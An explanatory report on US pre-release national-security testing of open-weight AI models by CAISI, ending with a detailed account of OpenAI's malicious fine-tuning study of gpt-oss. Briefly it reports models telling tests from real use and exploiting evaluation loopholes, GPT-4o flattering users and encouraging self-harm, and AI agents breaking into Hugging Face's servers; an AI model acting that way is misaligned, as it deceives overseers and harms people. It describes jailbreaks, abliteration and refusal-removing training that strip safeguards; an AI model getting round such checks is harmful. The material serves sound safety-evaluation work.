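# Pre-release national-security testing of American open-weight AI models by CAISI

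## What CAISI is and why open weights change the test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is an office of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, chiefly whether a model can help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. It runs some of these tests before a model reaches the public. Several American companies, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind among them, publish some of their models for anyone to download, and a model of that kind is harder to test well and much harder to fix afterwards. Whether CAISI can do the job for American models of this kind comes down to four questions:

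1. May CAISI test them, and on whose authority?
2. Can it get them in time, and in a form that testers can work with?
3. Can it measure the risks with the people and equipment it has?
4. Has any American developer asked it to, by handing over such a model before release?

A yes to one of these questions settles little about the others. An office with full legal authority can't test a model that nobody sends it, and testers who lack the necessary skill gain little from early access. The evidence is also patchy. Some comes from public documents and some from unnamed officials talking to reporters. For instance, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models.

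### An office that measures and advises

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. NIST does not regulate industries or enforce mandatory standards, according to IEEE's *NIST*, and neither does CAISI. It is a research unit whose head reports to NIST's director, and companies bring it their models voluntarily, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. The office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order kept the existing statutory definition, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reported, so the new name did not change what the office tests. Most documents about its testing use the older name, CAISI.

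NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists CAISI's duties. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, assesses both American and adversary systems, and helps write voluntary standards. It coordinates with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. The list does not include licensing, and CAISI has no power of its own to stop a developer from releasing a model after an alarming test result.

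The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), contrasts CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. CAISI does similar testing, but it offers advice instead of prescribing standards. In October 2026 it joined two security agencies in issuing ten practices for handling AI agents that go out of control during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes all ten as voluntary.

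When a CAISI test works, it does so by producing new information, which the developer can use to fix the model and the rest of the government can use to prepare. The timing of that information is therefore very important, and open weights change it.

### What changes when the weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights on servers the developer controls, and users send in requests and get answers back. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes its code and training data. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper.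 Some companies control your dealings with the helper, while an open-weight model is one "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with."

Developers protect closed models by training them to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for misuse. Filters and monitoring are separate software, so anyone who hosts a downloaded copy can leave them out. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download, but users can remove it by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples) or by using a technique called abliteration. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's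 safeguards, and that developers can at best make this onerous.

Closed models can also give out dangerous information, so having safeguards does not prove that they are safe. In the spring of 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Within 12 hours of testing, each model had given them information usable in an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

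After a failure, a closed developer can still ban the account, tighten the filter, or pull the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models come with "no undo button." Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading over 3 million times a month, because every downloaded copy would go on working even if OpenAI deleted its own.

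This argument from irreversibility has a limit, because withdrawing a model can still slow its spread. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted in its 2024 study of open weights that very large models usually run in commercial data centers. A takedown request to a few cloud companies could therefore make the biggest models much less available. It would do little about a small model on a laptop, or about a foreign government with its own data center. NTIA also pointed out that the French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive such a request. After a withdrawal, a developer still could not be confident that the dangerous copies were gone.

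None of this shows that publishing weights is a mistake. Independent researchers can study open models in ways that closed models do not allow. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that defenders need open models to find and repair weaknesses. Within days, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. CBS News reported a case that supports the letter's argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's own investigation, so it used open-weight models instead. Testing can measure how dangerous a particular model is, but it cannot settle this dispute.

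### What the test has to do

A pre-release test is one that testers finish before the public can use the model, which for an open-weight model means before the developer publishes the weights. Suppose CAISI finds, a month after launch, that a model writes working attacks on hospital software. If the model is closed, the developer can still block the behavior the same week, but if the weights are already public, the finding is useful mainly to the hospitals. NTIA noted in 2024 that most research on what open-weight models can do happens after their release, so the evidence that would justify holding one back may appear only once it is out.

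In practice, the test has to finish some time before publication, because the available fixes are slow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Adding safeguards is a sensible response to an uncertain result when the company controls the servers. An open-weight developer with the same result has worse options. It can retrain the model, perhaps on data with the dangerous material filtered out, but retraining from scratch takes a long time. It can also offer the model through its own servers first and publish the weights later, if at all, or keep the weights private. All of these options are much easier to consider two months before launch than two days before.

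The test must also measure the model with its safeguards removed. A refusal shows how the model behaves as shipped, which matters a lot for a closed model because most people can reach only that version. But for an open-weight model, a version without safeguards will be on the internet soon after release. CAISI has some practice with such versions. Developers often supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

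Besides removing refusals, attackers will try to make the model better at the harmful task. Elicitation is testers' term for trying to bring out the most a model can do, through better prompts, tools such as a web browser or a code editor, or further training. The result is a lower limit on the model's abilities. If a team spends a week trying to get a model to break into a test system and fails, it has learned only that a week of its own effort was not enough. Attackers will have years to work with the same weights, and they will have tools that do not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues also caution that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a poor score may understate what the model can do.

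For open weights, elicitation has to include training the model for harmful tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a requirement of any worst-case assessment, and OpenAI's Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, named the method malicious fine-tuning. Testers who can only prompt the model through a developer's website cannot do this training, so they need either the weights or a developer willing to do it for them.

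There is no natural point at which testers should stop pushing a model. With enough expert data, they could train a mediocre model to do something alarming, but the result would reflect the data more than the model. An attacker with the same data could have used it on another model anyway. This is one reason testers need to put the same effort into models that are already available and compare the results.

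Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. NTIA's version uses three baselines: closed models, ordinary technology such as search engines, and open-weight models that are already out. The result can depend on which baseline is used. A new open-weight model might be no more capable than a closed one that millions of people use and still add a great deal of risk, because the closed model has filters and a company monitoring its use. Compared with an equally capable foreign open-weight model, the same release might add almost no risk.

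Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but it is easy to abuse. If each of ten successive releases is a little more capable than the last, and testers compare each one only with its predecessor, all ten will look harmless, even though the tenth may be far more dangerous than anything that existed before the first. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline as well would reveal the cumulative increase in risk. NTIA itself warned that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

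The demanding version of the test takes a lot of work, and only the few most capable open-weight models warrant it. *Beyond the Binary* points out that even the ten most downloaded models differ too much in ability to be judged as one class.

### What testers look for

In cybersecurity, the worry is that a model will find software flaws and exploit them automatically against many targets. CAISI's cyber team tests whether a model can find a vulnerability, write code to exploit it, and automate the steps in between. A common exercise is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. A more ambitious test uses a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to move from one computer to the next through a multi-step attack. A major advantage of these tests is that the model has to carry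 out the attack, so it is clear whether it succeeded.

Tests in biology and chemistry can't be as direct, because no responsible tester will let a model guide someone to a real weapon to see whether it works. Testers have to use proxies, such as questions about dangerous agents or design problems on a computer. NIST lists the prediction and design of biological molecules among the abilities that CAISI's team evaluates. Testers may also cover the practical knowledge that experienced laboratory workers have but textbooks leave out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites one such test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, in which the model has to work out why an experiment failed.

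The troubleshooting matters because a model that only recites facts about pathogens adds little to the danger, since plenty of those facts are in any university library. NTIA described the risk that a model lowers the barrier for people who are not experts. A beginner who gets stuck and does not know what went wrong would normally give up. A model that can look at the failed result and suggest the next step may be more dangerous than one that scores higher on the exam. The beginner would still need materials, equipment and some luck. The Government Accountability Office made a similar point about its own tests. Its investigators filled out the attack plans with outside sources and their own experience, and the success of a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond the information the models gave.

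An uplift study directly measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly split people into two groups, give both the same task and internet access, and give only one group the model. The uplift is the difference in how far the two groups get. For weapons, the task has to be a harmless substitute, and the study needs volunteers, supervision and often a laboratory, so it can take months. Question sets take hours, so testers facing a release date rely on them and then have to guess how much a model that scores high would help a real beginner.

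## 2023 to mid-2025: what the government was authorized to test

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, set the first federal rules for powerful AI models. It required developers to report on their tests, but not to hand over their models. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as defunct. Some of CAISI's work grew out of tasks in the order, but nothing that replaced it by mid-2025 placed a comparable duty on American developers.

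### Reports without models

The order applied to what Biden's officials called "dual-use foundation models." The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Examples included models that made it substantially easier for non-experts to produce biological or chemical weapons, and models that could automatically find and exploit software flaws in many targets.

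The part of the definition about modification suits open-weight models well, since anyone can retrain them. The definition also covered models released with safeguards against the dangerous uses, so training a model to refuse did not exempt it.

Biden imposed the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. The Commerce Department had to require companies to report their training plans, who held the weights and how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report the results of any relevant tests it had conducted, such as those on biological weapons or software vulnerabilities. A company that had run none had no results to report. The reporting section did not give officials a copy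 of the model or the power to delay its release.

Size was another problem. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. (For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.) Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest American open-weight model of 2024, fell below it. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta's technical report gives about 15.6 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

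6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is less than 40% of the threshold, so the interim rule did not require Meta to report on this model. A computing limit is easy to apply because a company knows how much computing it has used. But it is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate as developers learn to train better models with less computing.

### The study of open weights

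The order also gave Commerce 270 days to study models with widely available weights and recommend a policy. NTIA, which did the study, asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), at the end of July.

NTIA recommended that the government leave the weights of existing models unrestricted and actively watch for growing risks. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) presented this as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available. In the study itself, NTIA was more cautious and thought the evidence was too thin to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

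NTIA argued against acting at once partly because a ban on publishing weights would stop researchers and regulators from gathering the evidence they needed to decide whether a ban made sense. This is a good argument for models of modest ability, from which outsiders can learn a lot at little risk. It is much weaker for the first open model that has a dangerous capability, because nobody can take back the weights once they are published. NTIA recognized this problem and noted that restrictions work best before a capability has appeared in any open-weight model.

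NTIA proposed to get around this by looking at closed models first. If the best closed models could do something in January and open models caught up a year later, officials would have a year to prepare. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to keep measuring it. It also wanted the government to encourage audits of the most advanced closed models, and require them where it had the authority. The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, was already planning to test leading models before and after release, and NTIA expected those tests to help predict what open models would do later.

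Testing closed models is a sensible way to anticipate what open models will be able to do, but it can't replace testing the open model itself. A result for one company's closed model does not show whether a particular open release has caught up, or how easily an attacker could train it further. The method also depends on open models trailing closed ones by long enough for defenders to prepare. A lag of a year would give the people who defend power grids time to act on a warning, but six weeks would leave them almost none.

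NTIA also proposed testing open models directly. It recommended that the government set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available, and that the results be made public as far as possible. Computing power and parameter counts would be only a first filter. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Only the larger model had enough parameters to meet the order's definition.

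NTIA wrote that the United States could not yet monitor many of the risks from foundation models or respond to them effectively, and much of its advice was about building that capacity. It wanted agencies to choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign, and decide in advance what to do when a model crossed it. The possible responses ranged from milder safeguards to allowing only hosted access or keeping the model from the public altogether. NTIA also acknowledged that monitoring done badly could cost a lot of money without reducing the risks much.

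Less than six months after NTIA's study came out, Trump revoked the order that had commissioned it. There is no public sign that any agency had written the criteria for pre-release testing by then.

### Draft guidance for developers who publish weights

The AI Safety Institute was meanwhile writing guidance for developers. It published the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), also in July 2024. The institute drew on comments from more than 70 experts for a second draft, which NIST announced in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on January 15, 2025, five days before the revocation. The changes were partly meant to make the guidance more useful to developers of open models.

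Some of the changes also softened the guidance. In the first draft, the institute asked each developer to identify a level of misuse risk it would consider unacceptable. In the corresponding passage, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) instead asks developers to match expected capabilities with suitable safeguards, keeping their own tolerance for risk in mind. The institute also replaced a goal about managing model theft with one about preventing unauthorized access "if necessary," which makes more sense for a company that plans to give the weights away. The AI Alliance, an industry group for open AI that Meta and IBM helped found, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

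Even so, the second draft set demanding guidelines for developers who planned to publish weights. It recommended that they test the model before release and bring out its best performance, including by fine-tuning it. They should consider attackers with every level of access, from users of a website to people who have the weights. They should account for any advantage attackers would have over the testers in time or money when interpreting the results, and leave a margin of safety for what attackers might learn after the release. If they could not manage the remaining risk, they should decide whether to change or delay the release.

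An appendix on safeguards suggested releasing a model in stages. A developer could first offer it through an API, which lets outside software use a model on the developer's servers, and publish the weights after seeing how people used it. But most users of a hosted model can't retrain it freely, so a few months without misuse would reveal little about what attackers could do with the weights. Staged release therefore works best as a supplement to the fine-tuning tests.

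The appendix also mentioned training methods that make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning. After publishing a model, developers could work with hosting websites to deal with versions built for misuse. These measures are useful, but the institute warned that safeguards vary widely in effectiveness and that developers should not rely on them without evidence.

The recommendations were all voluntary and concerned tests that developers would run or arrange themselves. The comment period closed in March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have finished the document. ExecutiveGov still listed it as a draft when describing NIST's later plans for securing AI systems. NIST has published later documents in the same series, including AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluating language models.

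### The first agreements and the first tests

The institute had no right to see unreleased models, but it could ask developers for access. On August 29, 2024, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, two developers of leading closed models. Each agreement set terms for the institute to access the company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute, to give the companies feedback.

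The two institutes published their first joint results in November 2024. They had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October, examining its safeguards and its abilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. The American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

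In December the institutes reported on OpenAI's o1, covering the same areas except safeguards. The American institute tested o1 on 40 public cybersecurity challenges. The model solved 45 percent of them, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35 percent. The institutes described their findings as preliminary, which seems right given the short time they had for testing before the launch.

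These tests showed that voluntary access could work, since two competing companies each let government testers examine a commercially valuable, unreleased model. But both models were closed, so the tests did not address the harder problem of what an attacker could do by retraining the weights.

Meta does not appear to have offered Llama 3.1 405B for a similar test. It published the weights on July 23, 2024, a week before NTIA's study came out and five weeks before the institute announced its first agreements to test unreleased models. Meta was not a party to those August agreements. Neither Meta nor the institute announced a government test of the model before release, though they could have arranged one privately.

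### What replaced the order

The agreements did not depend on the reporting duty, so they could continue without it. (CAISI later renegotiated them and had added other developers by May 2026.) On January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed his own order on AI. It called for a new action plan and a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order.

On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his statement, he complained that censorship and regulation had gone on "under the guise of national security," but he kept national-security testing among the tasks he gave CAISI.

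Lutnick narrowed CAISI's focus to "demonstrable risks," giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. That term fits cyber tests better than the proxy tests used in biology. But because he named biosecurity, he is unlikely to have meant to exclude all indirect evidence.

CAISI would also search adversaries' AI systems for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control or exploit them, and represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation. Its job of looking for dangers in American models could conflict with its job of helping those models succeed. Companies may be more willing to share models with a friendly office, but the public has some reason to wonder how openly such an office would report bad news about an important American product.

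The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. One passage encouraged open models, and another covered testing frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. In the first, the administration argued that open-weight models help startups that don't want to depend on one supplier, businesses with data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and academics who need to examine a model closely. It added that such models could become global standards, so America needed leading ones of its own. It said the government should create a supportive environment for open models, but that whether to release a model openly was "fundamentally up to the developer."

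In the passage on testing, the administration said it wanted the government to evaluate frontier systems for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. CAISI would lead this work in partnership with the developers, with help from agencies that had relevant expertise. The administration reasoned that American models were ahead, so foreign adversaries would probably soon have models that posed the same dangers.

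The two passages are compatible, since a developer can give CAISI a model in May, fix what the testers find, and publish the weights in July. But the plan did not make its support for open models depend on a test, and it had no separate testing procedure for models whose weights would become public. The argument about a preview is also too weak for open weights, because once an American company publishes its best model, a foreign adversary can download it within the hour. Officials would need the results before publication to get any warning.

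### What CAISI may do, and what it cannot require

CAISI's strongest legal basis is the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress passed in the 2020 session. The institute cited it in both drafts of its guidance. One section, 15 U.S.C. 278h-1, directs NIST to work on standards, guidelines and measurement methods for AI, and to develop a voluntary framework for managing its risks. It also allows NIST's director to enter into contracts and cooperative research arrangements. These provisions are enough for NIST to write guidance, research how to measure models, and sign an agreement with a willing company.

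The Act does not mention CAISI, which Commerce set up administratively in 2023, and it does not order anyone to test whether unreleased models could help with weapons. In mid-2025, that testing relied on direction from the executive branch, chiefly Lutnick's list and the Action Plan. By CAISI's count, the plan gave it seventeen tasks, ranging from national-security evaluations to voluntary standards. Lutnick also designated CAISI as industry's main government contact for testing frontier AI.

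Executive direction is enough to let the government offer voluntary tests to companies, but it is easy to change. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, and Lutnick rewrote the institute's mission without a vote in Congress. Priorities can also shift while the formal tasks stay the same. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, including the spread of American AI through the economy, competition with China, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of the five explicitly covered finding dangerous capabilities in American models before release, although "secure deployment" could include it.

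None of the main texts up to July 2025 exempted open-weight models from testing. Biden's definition of a dual-use model and the draft guidance both covered open and closed models. Lutnick's list referred to AI systems in general, and the testing passage of the Action Plan to frontier systems. CAISI therefore had the same authority to test a willing company's open-weight model as to test a closed one. According to press reports, an exemption for open models first appeared in the federal testing framework of 2026.

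CAISI could not require a developer to announce a coming release, send the weights, provide a version without safeguards, or wait for the results. Biden's order had not given it these powers either. Revoking the order ended developers' duty to report, and CAISI would need the president or Congress to restore a similar requirement.

So the arrangement depended on what developers thought they would gain. The draft guidance points to one benefit, which is that government testers can draw on experts in biological and chemical weapons. Information about these weapons is often closely guarded, and a company may not have the expertise to judge whether its model gives dangerous help. For an open-weight developer, however, a worrying result might mean delaying the release or retraining the model while competitors publish theirs. A company that expects this may prefer to run its own tests and decide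 for itself.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, CAISI no longer needs an agreement with the developer to test the model, and it doesn't have to give notice. It can download the model like anyone else, remove its safeguards and train it further, within the terms of the license. This makes an open-weight model easier for the government to test than a closed one, but only after the results can no longer affect its release.

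## August 2025: how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing its weights

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs 16 gigabytes, so it can run on a good laptop.

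Before the release, OpenAI retrained the larger model the way an attacker might and measured how dangerous it became. Earlier developers of open models, including Google and Meta, had estimated the possible harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who ran the study, objected that refusal rates only measure the version the developer ships. OpenAI's method took far more work and depended on some judgments that outsiders could not check.

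### The threshold and the imagined attacker

OpenAI judges dangerous abilities by its Preparedness Framework, a company policy with a risk level called "High." A model is High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a closed product that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, and the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes additional safeguards around it. OpenAI could not enforce such safeguards on downloaded copies of gpt-oss, so a High result would have been a strong reason not to publish the weights.

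The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They assumed this attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on a finished one.

This is a generous budget. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $4.2 million, so the imagined attacker could spend an amount comparable to the cost of the training run, though not to the cost of all the research behind it.

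But OpenAI's threat model leaves out some realistic cases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and gave the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights (METR, 2025). An attacker could start from those weights without paying for the retraining. OpenAI treated this case as out of scope.

The study covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether a model can speed up AI research, but the researchers thought gpt-oss was too far below the High capability level in that area for extra training to get it to that level.

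### Training away the refusals

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and is trained to give more like those that score well. Developers normally use it to make a model more helpful or more cautious, but here the researchers gave high scores to answers that complied with unsafe requests.

The training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and with mild tuning of the training settings, the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI found that the released version avoided an unsafe answer 97.9 percent of the time when testers inserted known jailbreaks into requests about non-violent crime. That figure is useful to a business choosing a model for its customers, but it doesn't predict what an attacker could get out of the weights.

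### Biology, with a web browser

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a second round of reinforcement learning to make it better at dangerous biology, training it to alternate between reasoning and searching the web. They had seen browsing raise biology scores in earlier models.

The training data combined public biology question sets, internal sets on chemistry and laboratory know-how, and the browsing tasks used for OpenAI's Deep Research product. In early experiments, the model trailed human experts most at debugging laboratory procedures. The researchers therefore had o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, insert errors into real procedures from the internet, and then trained gpt-oss to find them.

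They used four main tests:

- **Tacit knowledge:** multiple-choice questions about obscure know-how at every stage of making a biological weapon.
- **Gryphon Free Response:** long written answers about the same stages, which another AI model grades against a detailed rubric.
- **ProtocolQA:** 108 short-answer questions in which the model has to fix a serious error in a published laboratory procedure.
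- **TroubleshootingBench:** questions about 52 procedures that PhD scientists had used themselves and that do not appear online.

The scores below, in percent, come from Wallace and colleagues. The Chinese models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were the strongest open-weight competitors in the comparison. They had no web access or malicious fine-tuning. The version of o3 tested could browse the web and did not refuse requests.

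| Model | Tacit knowledge | Gryphon | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| with refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| and with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| and with biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
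| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3 | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The original model scored zero on the Gryphon questions because it refused to answer them. With its refusals removed, it scored 62.5, about three times the expert baseline. A tester who evaluated only the original model would have reported no ability on this test.

Most of the remaining improvement came from browsing. The specialist biology training added less than five points on every test and only 0.3 on tacit knowledge. This could mean that gpt-oss was already near its limit or that OpenAI's biology dataset was too small to improve it much, and the scores don't show which.

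The tuned model scored about the same as o3 on tacit knowledge and the Gryphon questions, and well below it on both troubleshooting tests. The researchers write that the tuned model was one point ahead on tacit knowledge, but the plotted scores and the model card both show o3 ahead.

Results against other open models were mixed. DeepSeek and Qwen scored higher on the Gryphon questions without any tuning, although the researchers considered the differences to be within the noise. The clearest lead for gpt-oss was on TroubleshootingBench, where the tuned version beat the best open competitor by about seven points. That is only about four more correct answers out of 52, but the researchers found the lead statistically significant. The lead matters because beginners get stuck on practical troubleshooting. The original gpt-oss was already ahead on this test, so an attacker would get most of the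 advantage just by downloading it.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, also tested the tuned model. On four of SecureBio's own question sets, the model scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek with browsing. According to OpenAI, SecureBio also tried longer biological design tasks and manual red-teaming, and judged the tuned model less reliable than o3 overall.

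OpenAI had also tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of gpt-oss by filtering hazardous material from the training data and roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. The halving had little visible effect. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced this way. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by training the biology text back in. They didn't test this, and they list restoring the filtered documents among the steps that might have raised the scores.

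### Hacking, with a terminal

For the cyber version, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. The model worked on an isolated computer with common hacking tools installed, where it could type commands, read the results and try again. It also had a web browser. Because people publish solutions to these challenges online, the researchers had o3 search for every website with solutions, then blocked those sites and any page that contained a challenge's answer.

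OpenAI kept the hardest challenges, at the level of professional security workers, for the final test. Training raised the model's score on these by less than the margin of error, leaving it three percentage points below o3. OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

Training helped so little partly because the original model never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing helped the model make progress only 4 percent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks, and training on a few hundred more hacking puzzles did not fix these weaknesses.

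The researchers then tried to improve the model's performance by training it on successful solutions from a stronger internal model. They also tried scaffolding, software around the model that organizes its work, which had it propose several next steps and choose the best one. Neither method improved performance by more than four percentage points.

Repeated attempts were more promising. A hacker who fails can often try again, so what matters is the chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts. The researchers fitted this formula to their results:

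pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for how much the attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would need 28 attempts to reach a 75 percent chance of at least one success. But a model that fails once tends to fail again in the same way, which lowers α. At an α of 0.5, the same model would need about 730 attempts.

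gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts to reach 75 percent on the professional challenges. How worrying that is depends a lot on the kind of attack. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a company's live network probably could not, since hundreds of failed break-ins would attract attention.

### From the scores to the release

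OpenAI concluded that even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss performed below o3 overall, and it had already judged o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. It also concluded that gpt-oss added at most a little to the biological danger from open models that anyone could already download. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they say instead that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

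I find the cyber half of the first conclusion convincing for 2025, because a model that can't finish an easy cyber range is unlikely to run a sophisticated attack alone.

The biology half is weaker, because "below o3" may mean only slightly below the High threshold. According to METR, o3 beat the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI did treat as High, belongs to the same family of models as o3.

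Comparing gpt-oss with other open models has a different problem, because the baseline changes with each stronger release. When SecureBio did its tests, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open model available, and the tuned gpt-oss generally beat it. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them as well and concluded that it no longer advanced the state of the art by much, although gpt-oss itself had not become safer. The next developer can include gpt-oss in its own baseline, so small increases in risk can add up unnoticed.

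Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should consider absolute risk too. They add that even small open models may reach OpenAI's High capability threshold if progress continues at a similar pace. OpenAI did consider absolute risk by also testing gpt-oss against that threshold, which offers protection as long as the threshold stays fixed.

The researchers didn't fine-tune the Chinese models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what attackers could do with those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. This flaw strengthens the conclusion about gpt-oss, but it also makes the study a poor guide to the total danger from open models that were already public.

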